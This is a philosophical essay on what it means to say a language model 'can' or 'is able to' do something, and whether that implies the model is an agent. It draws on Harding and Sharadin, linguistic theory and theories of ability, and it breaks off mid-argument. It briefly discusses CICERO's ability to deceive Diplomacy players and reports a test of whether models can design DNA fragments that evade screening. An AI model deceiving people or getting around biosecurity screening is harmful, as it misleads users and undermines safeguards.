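# Can a language model be able to do things without being an agent?

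## What is said when a model is said to be able to do something

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People mostly describe such programs by what they can do, such as write code, translate a contract or pass an exam. These descriptions are *ability claims*, which have the form "S can φ" or "S is able to φ", where S names something and φ (the Greek letter phi) stands for something done. When S is a model, people usually call its abilities "capabilities", so a "capability claim" is an ability claim about a model. Philosophers have studied ability claims since the early twentieth century, nearly always claims about human beings.

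*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, takes as its first example for analysis the claim that "GPT-4 is able to pass the Multi State Bar Exam". The claim comes from OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, and the exam is part of the licensing test for American lawyers. Developers make similar claims in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses the model's "ability to accelerate internal AI R&D progress" and describes one benchmark as a test of whether models "can parse, cross-reference, and synthesize" dense documents. The EU AI Act also uses ability wording. Its *Article 51*, on which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk, relies on the definition in Article 3(63), under which a general-purpose model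 "displays significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

None of these sentences about models includes the claim that the model is an agent, that is, something that acts. People can accept the sentence about the bar exam whether they think of GPT-4 as an elaborate calculator or as a kind of mind. The European legislators seem to have wanted to leave this question open, or at least not to have needed a stronger claim. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics".

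Developers' documents do use the word "agent", usually as a trade term for a model together with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Anthropic tested a "five-agent team" in which all five agents ran on Fable 5.1, and OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "always-on agents" called dots to the system card of its model GPT-6 Astra. Using the word this way does not establish whether a model has agency. But Anthropic's card also has a passage on systems with a capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed action", which Anthropic applies to Mythos 5.1 among other models. So the documents may address agency even though their individual claims about ability do not.

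### Why Harding and Sharadin declare themselves agnostic

Harding and Sharadin give capability claims a common form, "M is able to φ", where M names a particular model and φ is a capability of interest. They use a model's name as the subject but "aim to remain agnostic" about how far present and future models are agents. They call language models "non-agents" for convenience, and don't intend their account to depend on this label. They report that most people accept it, and point to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever and to Patrick Butlin for discussion of the alternative.

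Harding and Sharadin need the disclaimer because they borrow from theories of ability that were made for human agents. According to the conditional analysis, an old and influential family of these theories, a person is able to φ if and only if she would φ if she chose, decided, intended or tried to. Choosing and intending are things agents do, so anyone who applies the formula unaltered to GPT-4 seems to assume that GPT-4 tries to do things, and a reader who doubts that will not accept the account. Harding and Sharadin keep the conditional but replace trying with a test of what best explains the model's output. They also want their account to apply to later models, which may well be more agent-like than GPT-4. An account that held only for non-agents might not cover those models. They argue that theirs is "future-proof" because it derives from accounts of agents.

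The paper applies a theory built around human choice to language models on the grounds that we use the same words for people and for things. It repeats examples from the philosopher Kittle, such as a warmer atmosphere that "is able to hold more moisture" and an asteroid that "can cause a mass extinction event". It calls the step from these examples to models very intuitive and defends it only briefly. Shared wording is some evidence of shared meaning, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is any use for understanding an atmosphere. A language model taking a law exam falls somewhere between a person and an atmosphere.

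### Subject, doer, agent

Talk of "the subject" of an ability claim can suggest three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *grammatical subject* is the noun phrase that the verb agrees with, and it can refer to almost anything. The subject of "this jug can hold two litres" is the jug, which doesn't act at all. The subject of "Rosa can catch measles" is Rosa, though measles is something that happens to her.

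The *doer* is whatever brings the event about. In "The storm can flatten the barn," the storm is both the grammatical subject and the doer, but nobody who hears the sentence thinks the storm has a purpose.

An *agent* in the philosophical sense is something that acts. Philosophers disagree about what acting requires, but most set requirements that a storm doesn't meet.

GPT-4 is the grammatical subject of the sentence about the bar exam, but that doesn't establish that GPT-4 is the doer. It is natural to hear it that way, since passing an exam involves answering questions. The impression is stronger when OpenAI announces that Astra "can take care of tedious tasks like filling out online forms", which is how one might describe a new clerk. Treating the model as the doer needs some care, though, because what Harding and Sharadin call the model is a mathematical function that takes a list of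 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. To get an answer, other software has to split the text into tokens beforehand and pick among the scored tokens afterwards. People who dispute whether a model is an agent often have different pieces of this system in mind.

Sometimes a person, rather than the model, does the thing in question. Harding and Sharadin leave for another paper claims of the form "U is able to φ using M", where U is a user. They point out that "Inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M" might be true even if M cannot create malware. The programmers are both the grammatical subject and the ones who act, and the model is their tool. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk has a mixed form. A model meets it if it has "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training to produce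 certain weapons. The model is the grammatical subject and is able to help, but the people make the weapon.

### Four senses of "agent"

"Agent" has weak senses and strong ones, and a claim about models that is trivial in one sense may be wild in another.

An agent in the *causal* sense is anything that brings about a change. Acid that dissolves a strip of zinc is an agent in this sense, and chemists call some substances oxidising agents without implying that they have minds. A language model running on a server also qualifies, because it causes text to appear on a screen.

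A *goal-directed* agent behaves in whatever way will bring about a certain end, and it changes its behaviour when circumstances change. A thermostat keeps a room at about twenty degrees by turning the heating on when someone opens a window and off when the sun comes in. Explaining the switching by naming that end is what philosophers call teleological explanation. They have long argued over whether such explanations are really causal explanations. Harding and Sharadin observe that one can test a teleological explanation without settling that argument, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system behaves as predicted.

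An *intentional* agent acts on beliefs and desires. A woman crosses the street because she wants bread and believes that the bakery opposite is open. If she believed it was closed, she would not cross. In 1963, Donald Davidson explained action by pairing a belief with a desire, while other philosophers, such as Alfred Mele, give intentions the central role. On most views the thermostat has no such states, though some philosophers would grant it a very thin version of them.

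A *responsible* agent can be answerable for what she does. A driver who runs a red light, for example, deserves blame. A two-year-old who throws a cup presumably wanted to throw it, so he is an intentional agent, but a sensible parent wouldn't hold him to account as they would the driver.

Harding and Sharadin do not choose among these senses. They write that their framework would still serve if GPT-4 turned out to be an agent "in some meaningful sense". They can hardly mean the causal sense, because GPT-4's agency in that sense is not in doubt. Their remark is most plausible as one about intentional agents, since the theories of human action they draw on are mostly about those. Their framework is harder to separate from goal-directedness, because their analysis depends on what a model's output is directed at.

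### General ability, specific ability and mere possibility

"Can" is at least as ambiguous as "agent". *General ability as generic ability?*, a short piece on two senses of "can", gives the example of a pianist locked in a cell with no piano. In one sense she can play the piano, since she learned years ago and has not forgotten. In another sense she can't, since she has no piano to play. Roughly, someone has the *general* ability to φ if her internal make-up is what φ-ing requires, and the *specific* ability if her surroundings also make it possible.

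Harding and Sharadin distinguish general claims about ability, which they call "generic", from specific ones by whether the claim is about a particular time. "Jian can hit a homerun" is generic, while "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch" is specific. Their schema is meant for generic claims. They take the terms from Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan, who proposed in 2017 that "can" by itself expresses specific ability, and that the general reading arises when speakers tacitly add something like "generally".

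*General ability as generic ability?* raises a good objection to that proposal. A pianist keeps her general ability to play even where pianos are scarce, although her own state and her surroundings do not generally allow her to play there. Mandelkern and his colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the tacit "generally" covers only situations in which the outer requirements are met. They offered "George makes great ratatouille" as an independent example of the same restriction. But George may have the vegetables, the pot and the stove on most evenings and hardly ever make the dish. The sentence is about how good the dish is when he does make it. It therefore doesn't support a tacit "generally" that selects situations with the right surroundings while holding the person's inner state fixed.

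The word "feasible" is also a problem for the view that a tacit "generally" can turn a specific ability claim into a general one. "It is feasible for her to play the piano" means something close to the specific claim. If the view were right, the sentence should also have a reading on which it is true of the pianist in her cell, but it doesn't seem to have one.

This question matters in practice for models, because we need some way to tell what belongs to the model from what belongs to its surroundings. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model computes. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of them for Mythos, and evaluates Mythos to measure "underlying capabilities". We can reasonably describe this as one general ability and two specific ones.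 Harding and Sharadin reach the same verdict about an imaginary filter that catches every harmful output of some kind. They hold that the model behind the filter keeps its generic ability but lacks the ability to exercise it where it is deployed. Some claims name the needed surroundings, as "if someone gives her a piano" does. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find previously unknown security flaws.

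"Can" also has what linguists call a *circumstantial* reading, on which it means only that the facts allow something to happen. On this reading, anyone who buys a ticket can win the lottery, and a toddler who bangs on a keypad can open the safe. This use involves no ability, general or specific, and nobody would say that the toddler is able to open safes.

Harding and Sharadin apply the point to an invented model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. Any string of tokens has some chance of coming out, so UNIFORM can, in the lottery sense, produce a perfect set of answers to the bar exam. They suggest that this sense of "can" lies behind the tempting argument that the model must be able to do something because it just did it. The conclusion follows in the lottery sense, but a law firm deciding whether to use the model is asking about a different sense of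 "can".

Some actual claims do not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Anthropic concludes from one test that its models "are capable of" designing DNA fragments that get past certain screening criteria, but adds that they do not succeed reliably. This is more than the toddler's luck with the keypad, because the models designed the fragments to fit the task. A theory of ability has to settle how much reliability an ability requires, and the answer may depend on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin note that even a single occurrence of some harmful outputs may be cause for concern.

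### Three questions about agency

On the circumstantial reading, the subject of "can" need not be an agent, since a loose tile can fall. But when people talk about what models can do, they mean ability, so the question of agency arises, in three forms.

An ability claim may presuppose that its subject is an agent. If it does, and GPT-4 is not an agent, then it is false, or even senseless, to say that GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam. This requirement could come from "can" itself or from the verb that follows it. Harding and Sharadin's second example is "CICERO is able to deceive humans", about a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Deceiving someone arguably involves meaning to mislead them, whereas passing an exam only requires getting enough answers right.

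A theory of ability can also be *neutral* about agency, meaning that its verdicts on ability claims do not depend on whether the subject is an agent. Whether any good theory is neutral is a separate question from what ability claims presuppose. Ordinary speakers might assume nothing about agency when they say what GPT-4 can do, but the best explanation of why they are right might still need a notion, such as trying, that applies only to agents.

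If a model became an agent, in the intentional or the responsible sense, its abilities might grow, or some sentences about them might become true in a fuller way. Its abilities might also stay exactly the same, with the change lying instead in what it is likely to attempt and who is responsible for the result.

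## What the grammar of "can" requires of its subject

English speakers use "can" and "is able to" for enzymes and warm air as well as for agents, and the sentences sound ordinary. So accepting OpenAI's sentence about the bar exam doesn't by itself commit anyone to the view that GPT-4 is an agent.

### Enzymes, detectors and warm air

Kittle (2023), *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, lists eight sentences that attribute an ability to something other than a single human being. Seven come from print, one of them adapted, and the eighth is the asteroid sentence that Harding and Sharadin repeat. Kittle uses the list to argue against the conditional analysis, but it is also a sample of the things English speakers say have abilities.

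Two of the sentences are poor evidence about non-agents because they are about people acting together. In one, leading scientists "were able to forge ahead", and in the other, observers wonder whether the United Nations is able to adapt to a shift in world politics. The sentence about certain enzymes that "are not able to digest fibrous proteins" is better evidence, because digesting is something an enzyme does, although an enzyme is an agent only in the causal sense.

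Two more sentences are about detection. The human visual system is able to determine an object's colour whatever the lighting, and physicists hoped ATLAS, an instrument at the Large Hadron Collider, would be able to detect the Higgs boson. A detector can get things wrong by missing a particle or registering one that isn't there. These sentences are the closest to what people say about language models, whose answers are also right or wrong.

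A warmer atmosphere that "is able to hold more moisture" isn't doing anything in particular. The last two sentences, that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction and that philosophical concepts "can destroy a civilisation", are about causing. Kittle finds the asteroid sentence unnatural and attributes this to its indicative mood ("could cause" is smoother). Both sentences also use "can" where the other six use "able to", so a reader can take them circumstantially, as claims about what the facts allow. "Able to" is harder to read that way, so the other six sentences are stronger evidence.

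An anonymous reviewer objected that some of these sentences may not involve the "can" of ability. Kittle replies that his main opponents, Mandelkern and colleagues, say their own theory covers subjects that are not obviously agents. That is a fair answer to them, but it leaves open whether "able" means the same thing for an enzyme as for a surgeon. One test is to use the word once for both kinds of case. If it has two meanings, the result sounds like a pun, as in "she took her hat and her leave". "Rosa is able to detect a gas leak, and so is the sensor in her kitchen" doesn't sound like one. "This jug is able to hold two litres, and so is Frank" does, but because of the two meanings of "hold". The test isn't decisive, but anyone who thinks "able" has two meanings needs to explain why the sentence about Rosa doesn't sound like a pun.

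### The part that the subject plays

Linguists call the part that something plays in an event its *thematic role*. David Dowty gave the idea an exact definition in 1989, which the talk *Events with benefits* (2026) quotes. Suppose that δ is a verb with n participants, x₁ to xₙ. The role of participant xᵢ is the set of all properties α for which the following holds:

□[δ(x₁, …, xₙ) → α(xᵢ)]

In Dowty's definition, the builder's role in "x builds y" is the set of properties that x must have if x builds y. A general role such as *agent* is the set of properties that the roles of many verbs have in common. Whether something is an agent in the grammarian's sense therefore depends on what follows from the sentence, which depends on the verb.

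The subject of an ability claim keeps whatever role the main verb gives it. In "The locksmith opened the safe with a drill", the locksmith is the agent, the drill is the *instrument*, and the safe undergoes the change. The drill or the safe can also be the subject, as in "The drill opened the safe" and "The safe opened." In "The blast opened the safe", the subject is a *cause*, which brings the event about without being anybody's tool. All of these subjects also work with "can". Locksmiths, drills and explosions can open safes, and a safe with an inside handle can open from within. The verb "pass" doesn't specify its subject's role, so GPT-4 could be an instrument or an agent in the sentence about the bar exam.

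"Able to" is more restrictive than "can", but it doesn't require its subject to be an agent either. "It can rain in June" is good English, but "It is able to rain in June" is not. Similarly, we can say "There can be delays" but not "There are able to be delays". "It" and "there" don't refer to anything in these sentences, and "able to" apparently needs a subject that refers to something, because there has to be a thing that has the ability. Warm air meets this requirement without being an agent, since we can say that it is able to hold more water vapor than cold air.

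### Which verbs accept inanimate subjects

Many verbs restrict their subjects much more than "able to" does. Folli and Harley, in *Consuming Results in Italian & English*, point out that the sea can destroy a beach, but we don't say that the sea ate the beach. A tornado can kill someone but not murder him, and sickness can imprison a man but not jail him. Minkoff, in *Argument Structure and Animacy Entailment*, adds that Mary can steal money but the wind can't.

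Folli and Harley propose that an English verb phrase contains a silent element that introduces the subject. This element is either CAUSE, which requires only a subject that could be a cause, or DO, which requires an animate agent. "Destroy" goes with CAUSE and "eat" with DO, so "The sea ate the beach" sounds wrong. "The sea ate away the beach" is fine because "away" adds a result, and a phrase that describes a result can go with CAUSE, so the subject doesn't have to be animate.

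Folli and Harley later loosened the requirement. *Agents are anti-telic* (Chen, 2025) reports that in 2008 they argued against treating will as the mark of an agent and adopted James Higginbotham's notion of "teleological capability", meaning the subject's "inherent qualities and abilities" for taking part in the event. On this view, the subject must itself have the qualities and abilities the event requires, but it doesn't need a mind.

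This requirement is itself a kind of ability. Suppose the subject of "translate" must have the inherent qualities and abilities for translating. A model that can translate Latin then seems to meet the requirement, whether or not it is an agent. But this means the requirement doesn't help us find out whether the model has the ability. Chen objects that applying the notion depends largely on intuition and that nobody has developed a formal test for it. The objection is especially strong for language models, because people have different intuitions about what is inherent in a model.

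Chen prefers to identify agents by the sentences they occur in. In Mandarin, a sentence that is word for word "Xiaohong snapped that branch for a long time" can mean that she spent a long time trying to snap it. The sentence is unacceptable with "the big wind" as its subject, so the grammar here seems to depend on whether the subject can try. Chen, though, explains this by saying that agents are the subjects that don't occur with predicates that have a built-in end point. By this rule, a ball that rolls under a table is an agent, but Luisa is not an agent when she runs home. Chen admits that the rule may need refining. Still, a grammarian could evidently call GPT-4 an agent without attributing any purpose to it.

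In *Dispositional causation*, Copley doubts that grammar requires animate subjects in some constructions that seem to require them, because certain inanimate subjects are acceptable there. Copley explains which subjects are acceptable by what they can cause, given their dispositions, which include both people's intentions and the physical tendencies of things. If "translate" worked this way, a model's settled tendency to produce translations might meet the verb's requirement as well as a translator's intention to produce one.

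### Testing for a presupposition

A *presupposition* is something a speaker must take for granted to use a sentence properly. Anyone who says "Rosa has stopped smoking" takes for granted that Rosa used to smoke. The sign of a presupposition is that it survives when the speaker denies the sentence, asks whether it is true, or puts it after "if". "Rosa hasn't stopped smoking," "Has Rosa stopped smoking?" and "If Rosa has stopped smoking, she'll be irritable" all still suggest that she used to smoke, though none of them commits the speaker to the claim that she no longer smokes.

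We can do the same with "The model is able to translate Latin":

- The model isn't able to translate Latin.
- Is the model able to translate Latin?
- If the model is able to translate Latin, the library needn't hire anyone.

All three sentences do commit the speaker to there being a model, because they contain the words "the model". But someone who thinks the model is an elaborate calculator can use any of them without giving up that view. The subject can even be something that is plainly not an agent. "This toaster isn't able to translate Latin" is true, though pointless to say. By contrast, "This toaster isn't sorry about the toast" is hard to call true or false, because being sorry presupposes a subject with feelings.

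A sentence can also commit a speaker to agency without presupposing it. "Rosa murdered her landlord" *entails* that she meant to do him harm, meaning that it can't be true unless she did. The tests above would miss this entailment because it disappears when the sentence is denied. We can find it by adding a clause that contradicts it, since "Rosa murdered her landlord but meant him no harm" contradicts itself. By contrast, "The model is able to translate Latin but has no beliefs or aims" is consistent. Some people will think it false because they believe nothing without beliefs could manage Latin, but that objection rests on a view about translation and the mind rather than on the meaning of "able to".

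Any English speaker can check these judgements, though some may hear the sentences differently. If the judgements are right, "able to" neither presupposes nor entails that its subject is an agent in the intentional sense. A philosopher may still hold that only agents have abilities, but she will have to base her argument on what abilities are rather than on grammar.

### Translate, deceive, refuse, promise

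In 2023, Google wrote that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) gives the sentence as an example of how technology companies describe their products. Few people would deny that Gemini generates code, but people disagree about whether it understands code. Since the same "can" applies to all three verbs, the difference must come from what the verbs imply.

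"Translate" is among the verbs that require little of their subjects. People judge a translation by comparing it with the original, and for most purposes they don't ask what happened inside the translator.

"The model refused" and "The model didn't refuse" both presuppose that somebody asked the model for something. Neither has to presuppose that the model is an agent, since drivers say that a car refuses to start and mean only that it won't. "The car is able to refuse to start" sounds wrong, but so does "The car is able to fail to start", and failing to start takes no agent. Both probably sound wrong because we don't usually call it an ability when something merely doesn't work, rather than because "able to" needs an agent. When a clerk refuses a request, however, we usually suppose that she could have granted it and decided not to. If we say that a model is able to refuse in that sense,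 we credit it with a decision.

"Promise" requires more of its subject, because to promise is to take on an obligation, and only a responsible agent can do that. A program can print "I promise you a refund", but that doesn't settle whether anyone has promised or, if so, who owes the money. Responsibility is better understood as part of what promising is than as a presupposition of the word. Someone might reasonably say, "The chatbot isn't able to promise anything. It's only a program", and this sounds true. If responsibility were a presupposition, the remark would sound as odd as the sentence about the toaster that isn't sorry.

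"Deceive" is harder to classify. "Rosa accidentally deceived her brother" is acceptable to many speakers, while "Rosa accidentally murdered her brother" isn't. Calm water can deceive swimmers. But someone accused of deceiving a friend may well deny it by saying that she never meant to mislead him. Rappaport Hovav and Levin (2024), in *Variable agentivity*, observe that many English verbs typically used of agents also have non-agentive uses. Such a verb may have a single meaning that leaves agency open, or two meanings. In a detailed study of "sweep", they find both kinds of variation in the same verb. "Deceive" may be similar.

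Harding and Sharadin's example about the Diplomacy-playing system, "CICERO is able to deceive humans", can therefore mean at least three things. It may mean that CICERO's messages can cause other players to believe falsehoods, which makes CICERO an agent only in the causal sense. It may mean that CICERO sends misleading messages because they help it win, and would send honest ones if those helped more. That would make CICERO a goal-directed agent. Or it may mean that CICERO can set out to make a player believe something CICERO takes to be false, which requires beliefs and aims.

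Someone who denies that CICERO is an intentional agent should reject the third claim but can accept the first two. She doesn't need a special sense of "able to" to do this, because the difference lies in the verb. The three claims also need different evidence. Finding players who believed a false message is enough for the first. Testing the second would require changing the game so that honesty was the better strategy, then seeing whether the messages changed. The third depends on whether anything in CICERO counts as a belief or an aim. Harding and Sharadin say that anyone who tests an ability claim must specify what counts as success. With "deceive", this choice also determines which of the three claims they are testing. A tester who has only counted misled players should say that CICERO can mislead people, because many readers will take "deceive" to imply intent.

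### What readers infer

Readers often infer more than a sentence means. Someone who reads that a model can translate Latin may conclude that it understands Latin, but the writer can add "though it doesn't understand a word" without contradicting herself. Psychologists study such inferences by describing the same thing in two ways. In an experiment that Petersen and Almor recount, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin. In one version she "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed her more and wanted her to pay more. Another team replicated the result in 2022.

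In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether people trust AI products more when they are described in humanlike language. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advice systems, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in humanlike language and one without it. Across two studies, 954 people recruited online saw every pair, with one product chosen at random to have the humanlike description and the other given the plain one. They had to say which product they would sooner trust for their own use, or which would give its users better output. In the first study, they answered both questions. On the question about their own use, they picked the product with the humanlike description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51 per cent), which was not statistically significantly different from an even split.

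Some of the descriptions used what Inie and colleagues call agency language, in which a system "collects", "monitors" or "chooses". People picked products described this way for their own use about 47 per cent of the time in the first study and about 55 per cent in the second. But the second study used agency language for different products, namely recommender systems and personal assistants. The humanlike versions of those products had also been popular in the first study, when the descriptions used words for thinking instead. The kind of product seems to have mattered at least as much as the wording. Participants' comments also suggest this; one wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people."

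Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story they had read. In it, a language model called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure, and several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agent version, which 57 students read, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice from "what it knew" about its users. In the instrument version, which 65 read, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give good advice and the data were the company's. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

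The AI's average responsibility rating was 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. Averages are a poor guide here because many ratings were at 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a regression model suited to such data. In this model, students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when they had read the agent version, but students with more experience did not (p = 0.032, so chance would produce a pattern this strong about three times in a hundred). "More experience" is relative, because half of the students rated their own experience at 10 or below out of 100.

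Petersen and Almor also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the agent version made all participants hold the company less responsible. The company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version, 72 against 69. Their conclusion comes from a regression in which the effect of the wording varies with experience. In such a regression, the coefficient for wording alone applies only to readers at one level of experience, so it can't show that the wording affected everyone in the same way.

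Neither experiment compared an ability claim with a sentence that differed from it only in the ability modal, so even a large and reliable effect would not show that "can" or "able to" implies agency. In the story about Dr. A.I., the wordings also differ in meaning. A reader who is told that a system tried to do something and knew certain facts may treat it as somewhat responsible simply because she believes what she read. The lack of an overall effect on trust is not evidence against the implication either, since people can take a system for an agent and trust it less for that reason.

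In his dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) found that after reading agentive descriptions of AI, people more easily processed sentences that make an AI the subject of a verb that normally needs an animate one. People who often read that models "refuse" and "decide" may therefore come to find such sentences unremarkable, and what these verbs require of their subjects could slowly change. A more useful way to learn what "able to" means now would be to show people the sentence "The model is able to translate Latin, but it has no aims of its own" and ask whether the speaker has contradicted herself.

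## Theories of ability with and without an agent in them

Philosophers who explain what abilities are have mostly had people in mind, and several of their theories include an agent in the definition, even though English lets us say that an elevator is able to do things. Two examples from *Agentive Modals* (2016), by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, help to show which theories include an agent. In one, a small child called Susie is watching a game of darts. She hardly ever hits the board, but she says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. In the other, someone says that an elevator "is able to carry three thousand pounds". Most of us hesitate to agree with Susie, but we accept the claim about the elevator if its cable is in good order.

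### Ability as possibility

The simplest theory treats an ability as a kind of possibility:

S is able to φ if and only if S φs in at least one accessible situation.

A situation is accessible if it matches the actual one in certain respects, and the conversation determines which. Mandelkern and colleagues trace the theory to Risto Hilpinen, David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, who developed it from 1969 onwards. Lewis pointed out that "John can speak Greek" may mean that John is fluent, or only that he has the body and brain to learn Greek, which an ape lacks. The possibility theory handles both meanings well. If accessible situations need only match the actual one in John's anatomy, they include some in which he grew up in Athens and speaks Greek. If they must also match it in what he has learned, they may include none in which he speaks Greek.

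The formula doesn't require S to be an agent. The elevator meets it, because in some accessible situation it carries the load. But an elevator with a badly frayed cable also meets it if there is some small chance that the cable holds. The formula likewise makes Susie's boast true, since nothing about her arm or the distance to the board rules out a bullseye. But the boast is clearly true only on the circumstantial reading of "can", which is that it can happen that Susie hits the bullseye.

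Mandelkern and colleagues argue that counting only normal situations as accessible would exclude some abilities people have. Susie, a small child who speaks English, is able to utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case." A small child who says this is at least as unusual as one who hits a bullseye, so the restriction would wrongly imply that Susie lacks this ability. Requiring that S φs in every accessible situation gives some sentences the wrong meaning. "Ginger is not able not to eat another cookie" would mean only that she eats one in some accessible situation, when it plainly means that she can't stop herself.

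The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised a different objection in 1976. Suppose Susie shuffles a pack of cards and draws one without looking. She is able to draw a card that is red or black, but Kenny would deny both that she is able to draw a red one and that she is able to draw a black one. This conflicts with the possibility theory, because if it is possible that she draws a red or black card, then it is possible that she draws a red one or possible that she draws a black one.

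In the seminar notes *Ability vs. control*, Mandelkern (2024) answers Kenny by asking how likely the claims are to be true. The chance that Susie can draw a red card seems to be a half, but it would be zero if the claim were false. We are reluctant to assert it because a probability of a half is too low.

This defence doesn't rescue the possibility theory. If Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, by luck, Mandelkern judges that there is a one in a thousand chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. Yet we are certain that she hits it in some possible situation. One in a thousand is the chance that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

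### What she would do if she tried

That is what the conditional analysis predicts. In the version that most of its defenders came to prefer, it is:

S is able to φ if and only if S would φ if S tried to φ.

Mandelkern and colleagues interpret the conditional using Robert Stalnaker's theory. On this theory, the conditional is true if S φs in the situation most like the actual one among those where S tries to φ. It is unsettled whether Susie hits a bullseye in that situation, which explains why we want neither to agree with her nor to contradict her. But she clearly would utter the sentence about the world if she tried.

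The word "tried" brings an agent into the formula. G. E. Moore had written "chose" in 1912, and others proposed "wanted" or "intended". Kittle explains why philosophers came to prefer "tried". A formula with "intended" implies that an intention accompanies every action, so any action without one is a counterexample. Philosophers such as Brian O'Shaughnessy understood trying as doing, on purpose, whatever one thinks the action requires, rather than as a separate mental event that comes before the action. This avoids many of the counterexamples, but it makes the theory harder to apply to a machine such as an elevator, which does nothing on purpose.

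The conditional analysis has a problem even when applied to people. In a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1968, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but Larry has such a severe phobia of them that he can't even try to take one. His hand works, and the nearest situation in which he tries is presumably one in which the phobia has gone, so he would take a sweet if he tried. The analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one. But he could take one only by trying, and he can't try, so he isn't able to. Roderick Chisholm made much the same objection.

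A defender can deny that Larry would succeed if he tried, since he might try and recoil. Mandelkern and colleagues have some sympathy with this reply, but it doesn't help with Len, who is in a coma. Len is not able to take a walk, yet if he tried to, he would be conscious and so would probably succeed.

The obvious fix is to add that S must be able to try. Kittle argues that this makes the theory circular. A theory based on choosing could add a similar condition without circularity, because choosing is one special kind of act and might be explained separately. But if trying to do something just is acting, then whether Larry can try depends on whether he can act, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

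In 1967, Chisholm proposed a fix that avoids the word "able" by requiring that nothing causally guarantees that the person won't try. Kittle replies with the case of Kasumi, who doesn't know that she has been entered in a prize draw. There is a 0.01 per cent chance that the organisers will ring her at 1:05 to say she has won, and she would then only have to confirm her details. They don't ring. Nothing guaranteed in advance that Kasumi wouldn't claim the prize at 1:06, and if she had tried to give her details, she would have got it. But it wasn't in her power to claim a prize she had never heard of. Chisholm's fix treats people as able to try whenever it is merely possible that they will, so luck can again make someone count as able.

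Larry's case shows that the conditional can be true when the ability is missing. J. L. Austin's example of a golfer shows that the conditional can also be false when the ability is present. A skilled golfer tries to make an easy shot and misses, but we may still say that he was able to make it.

### An action that she could try

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but no longer require that S try to do φ itself. Their *act conditional analysis* is:

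S is able to φ if and only if there is a practically available action A such that S would φ if S tried to do A.

The golfer missed because a gust of wind blew the ball off course. If he had tried to aim to the right of a certain tree, the ball would have reached the green, so there was an action that would have let him make the shot. An action is usually *practically available* to someone if they could reasonably decide on it in order to do the thing in question or to avoid doing it. This requires them to know that the action is a way of doing one or the other. Larry could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so the theory implies that he isn't able to take one.

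Whether S is able to do something can depend on what S knows. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and has one attempt. She can press any button, including the seventh, which wins. But she doesn't know that it wins, so pressing it isn't available to her as a way of winning, and we hesitate to say that she is able to win. A bystander who knows about the seventh button may say that she can win, since all she has to do is press it. Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading, on which we judge S's options by all the facts. On the subjective reading, we judge them by what S knows.

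This theory needs more of an agent than the plain conditional analysis does, because S has to know things and make reasonable decisions as well as being able to try things. It handles Lizzie and the golfer better, but it fits the elevator even less well.

It may not deal with Larry's case either. Kittle points out that people can have phobias without realising it. If Larry doesn't know about his phobia, he can think the matter over, reasonably decide to take a sweet, and then find that he can't reach for it. Kearl and Wallace's *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* gives a similar example, in which a well-meaning therapist has wrongly convinced a patient that she has no such phobia. In both cases, an action is practically available in the subjective sense to someone who can't perform it.

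Kearl and Wallace accept that the objective reading avoids the problem, because the facts about the patient include her phobia. But those facts must also determine which actions she is able to try. The theory then explains complicated abilities, such as getting a golf ball onto a green, in terms of simple ones, such as moving one's arms in a certain way. Philosophers call actions like moving one's arms, which we do without doing anything else first, *basic actions*. According to Kearl and Wallace, the theory takes the ability to perform them for granted.

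They make the same objection to a proposal in Lewis's posthumously published notes, that S is able to φ if S could φ by performing some basic action and there is no obstacle to performing it. An obstacle is something that would stop S even if things were slightly different, as a phobia would but a passing whim usually wouldn't. This proposal also starts from basic actions, which an elevator doesn't perform.

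How serious this gap is depends on the theory's purpose. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify what "can" means without reducing ability to something else, and Kearl and Wallace agree that a theory of meaning may take some abilities as given. The gap matters more for machines. We have a fair idea of what a golfer can try because we can try similar things ourselves, but nobody has a comparable list of basic actions for a language model. Producing a token might be one, or producing a whole answer, or there might be none.

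### Dependence and potentiality

The philosopher Paolo Santorio argues that agency was never part of the meaning of "able". In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio adds a condition to the possibility theory. "S is able to φ" is true if and only if:

- there is a circumstantially possible situation in which S φs;
- whether S φs depends on S's own intrinsic features, given the laws of nature and certain background facts; and
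- the possible situation is one of those in which S's φ-ing depends on S in this way.

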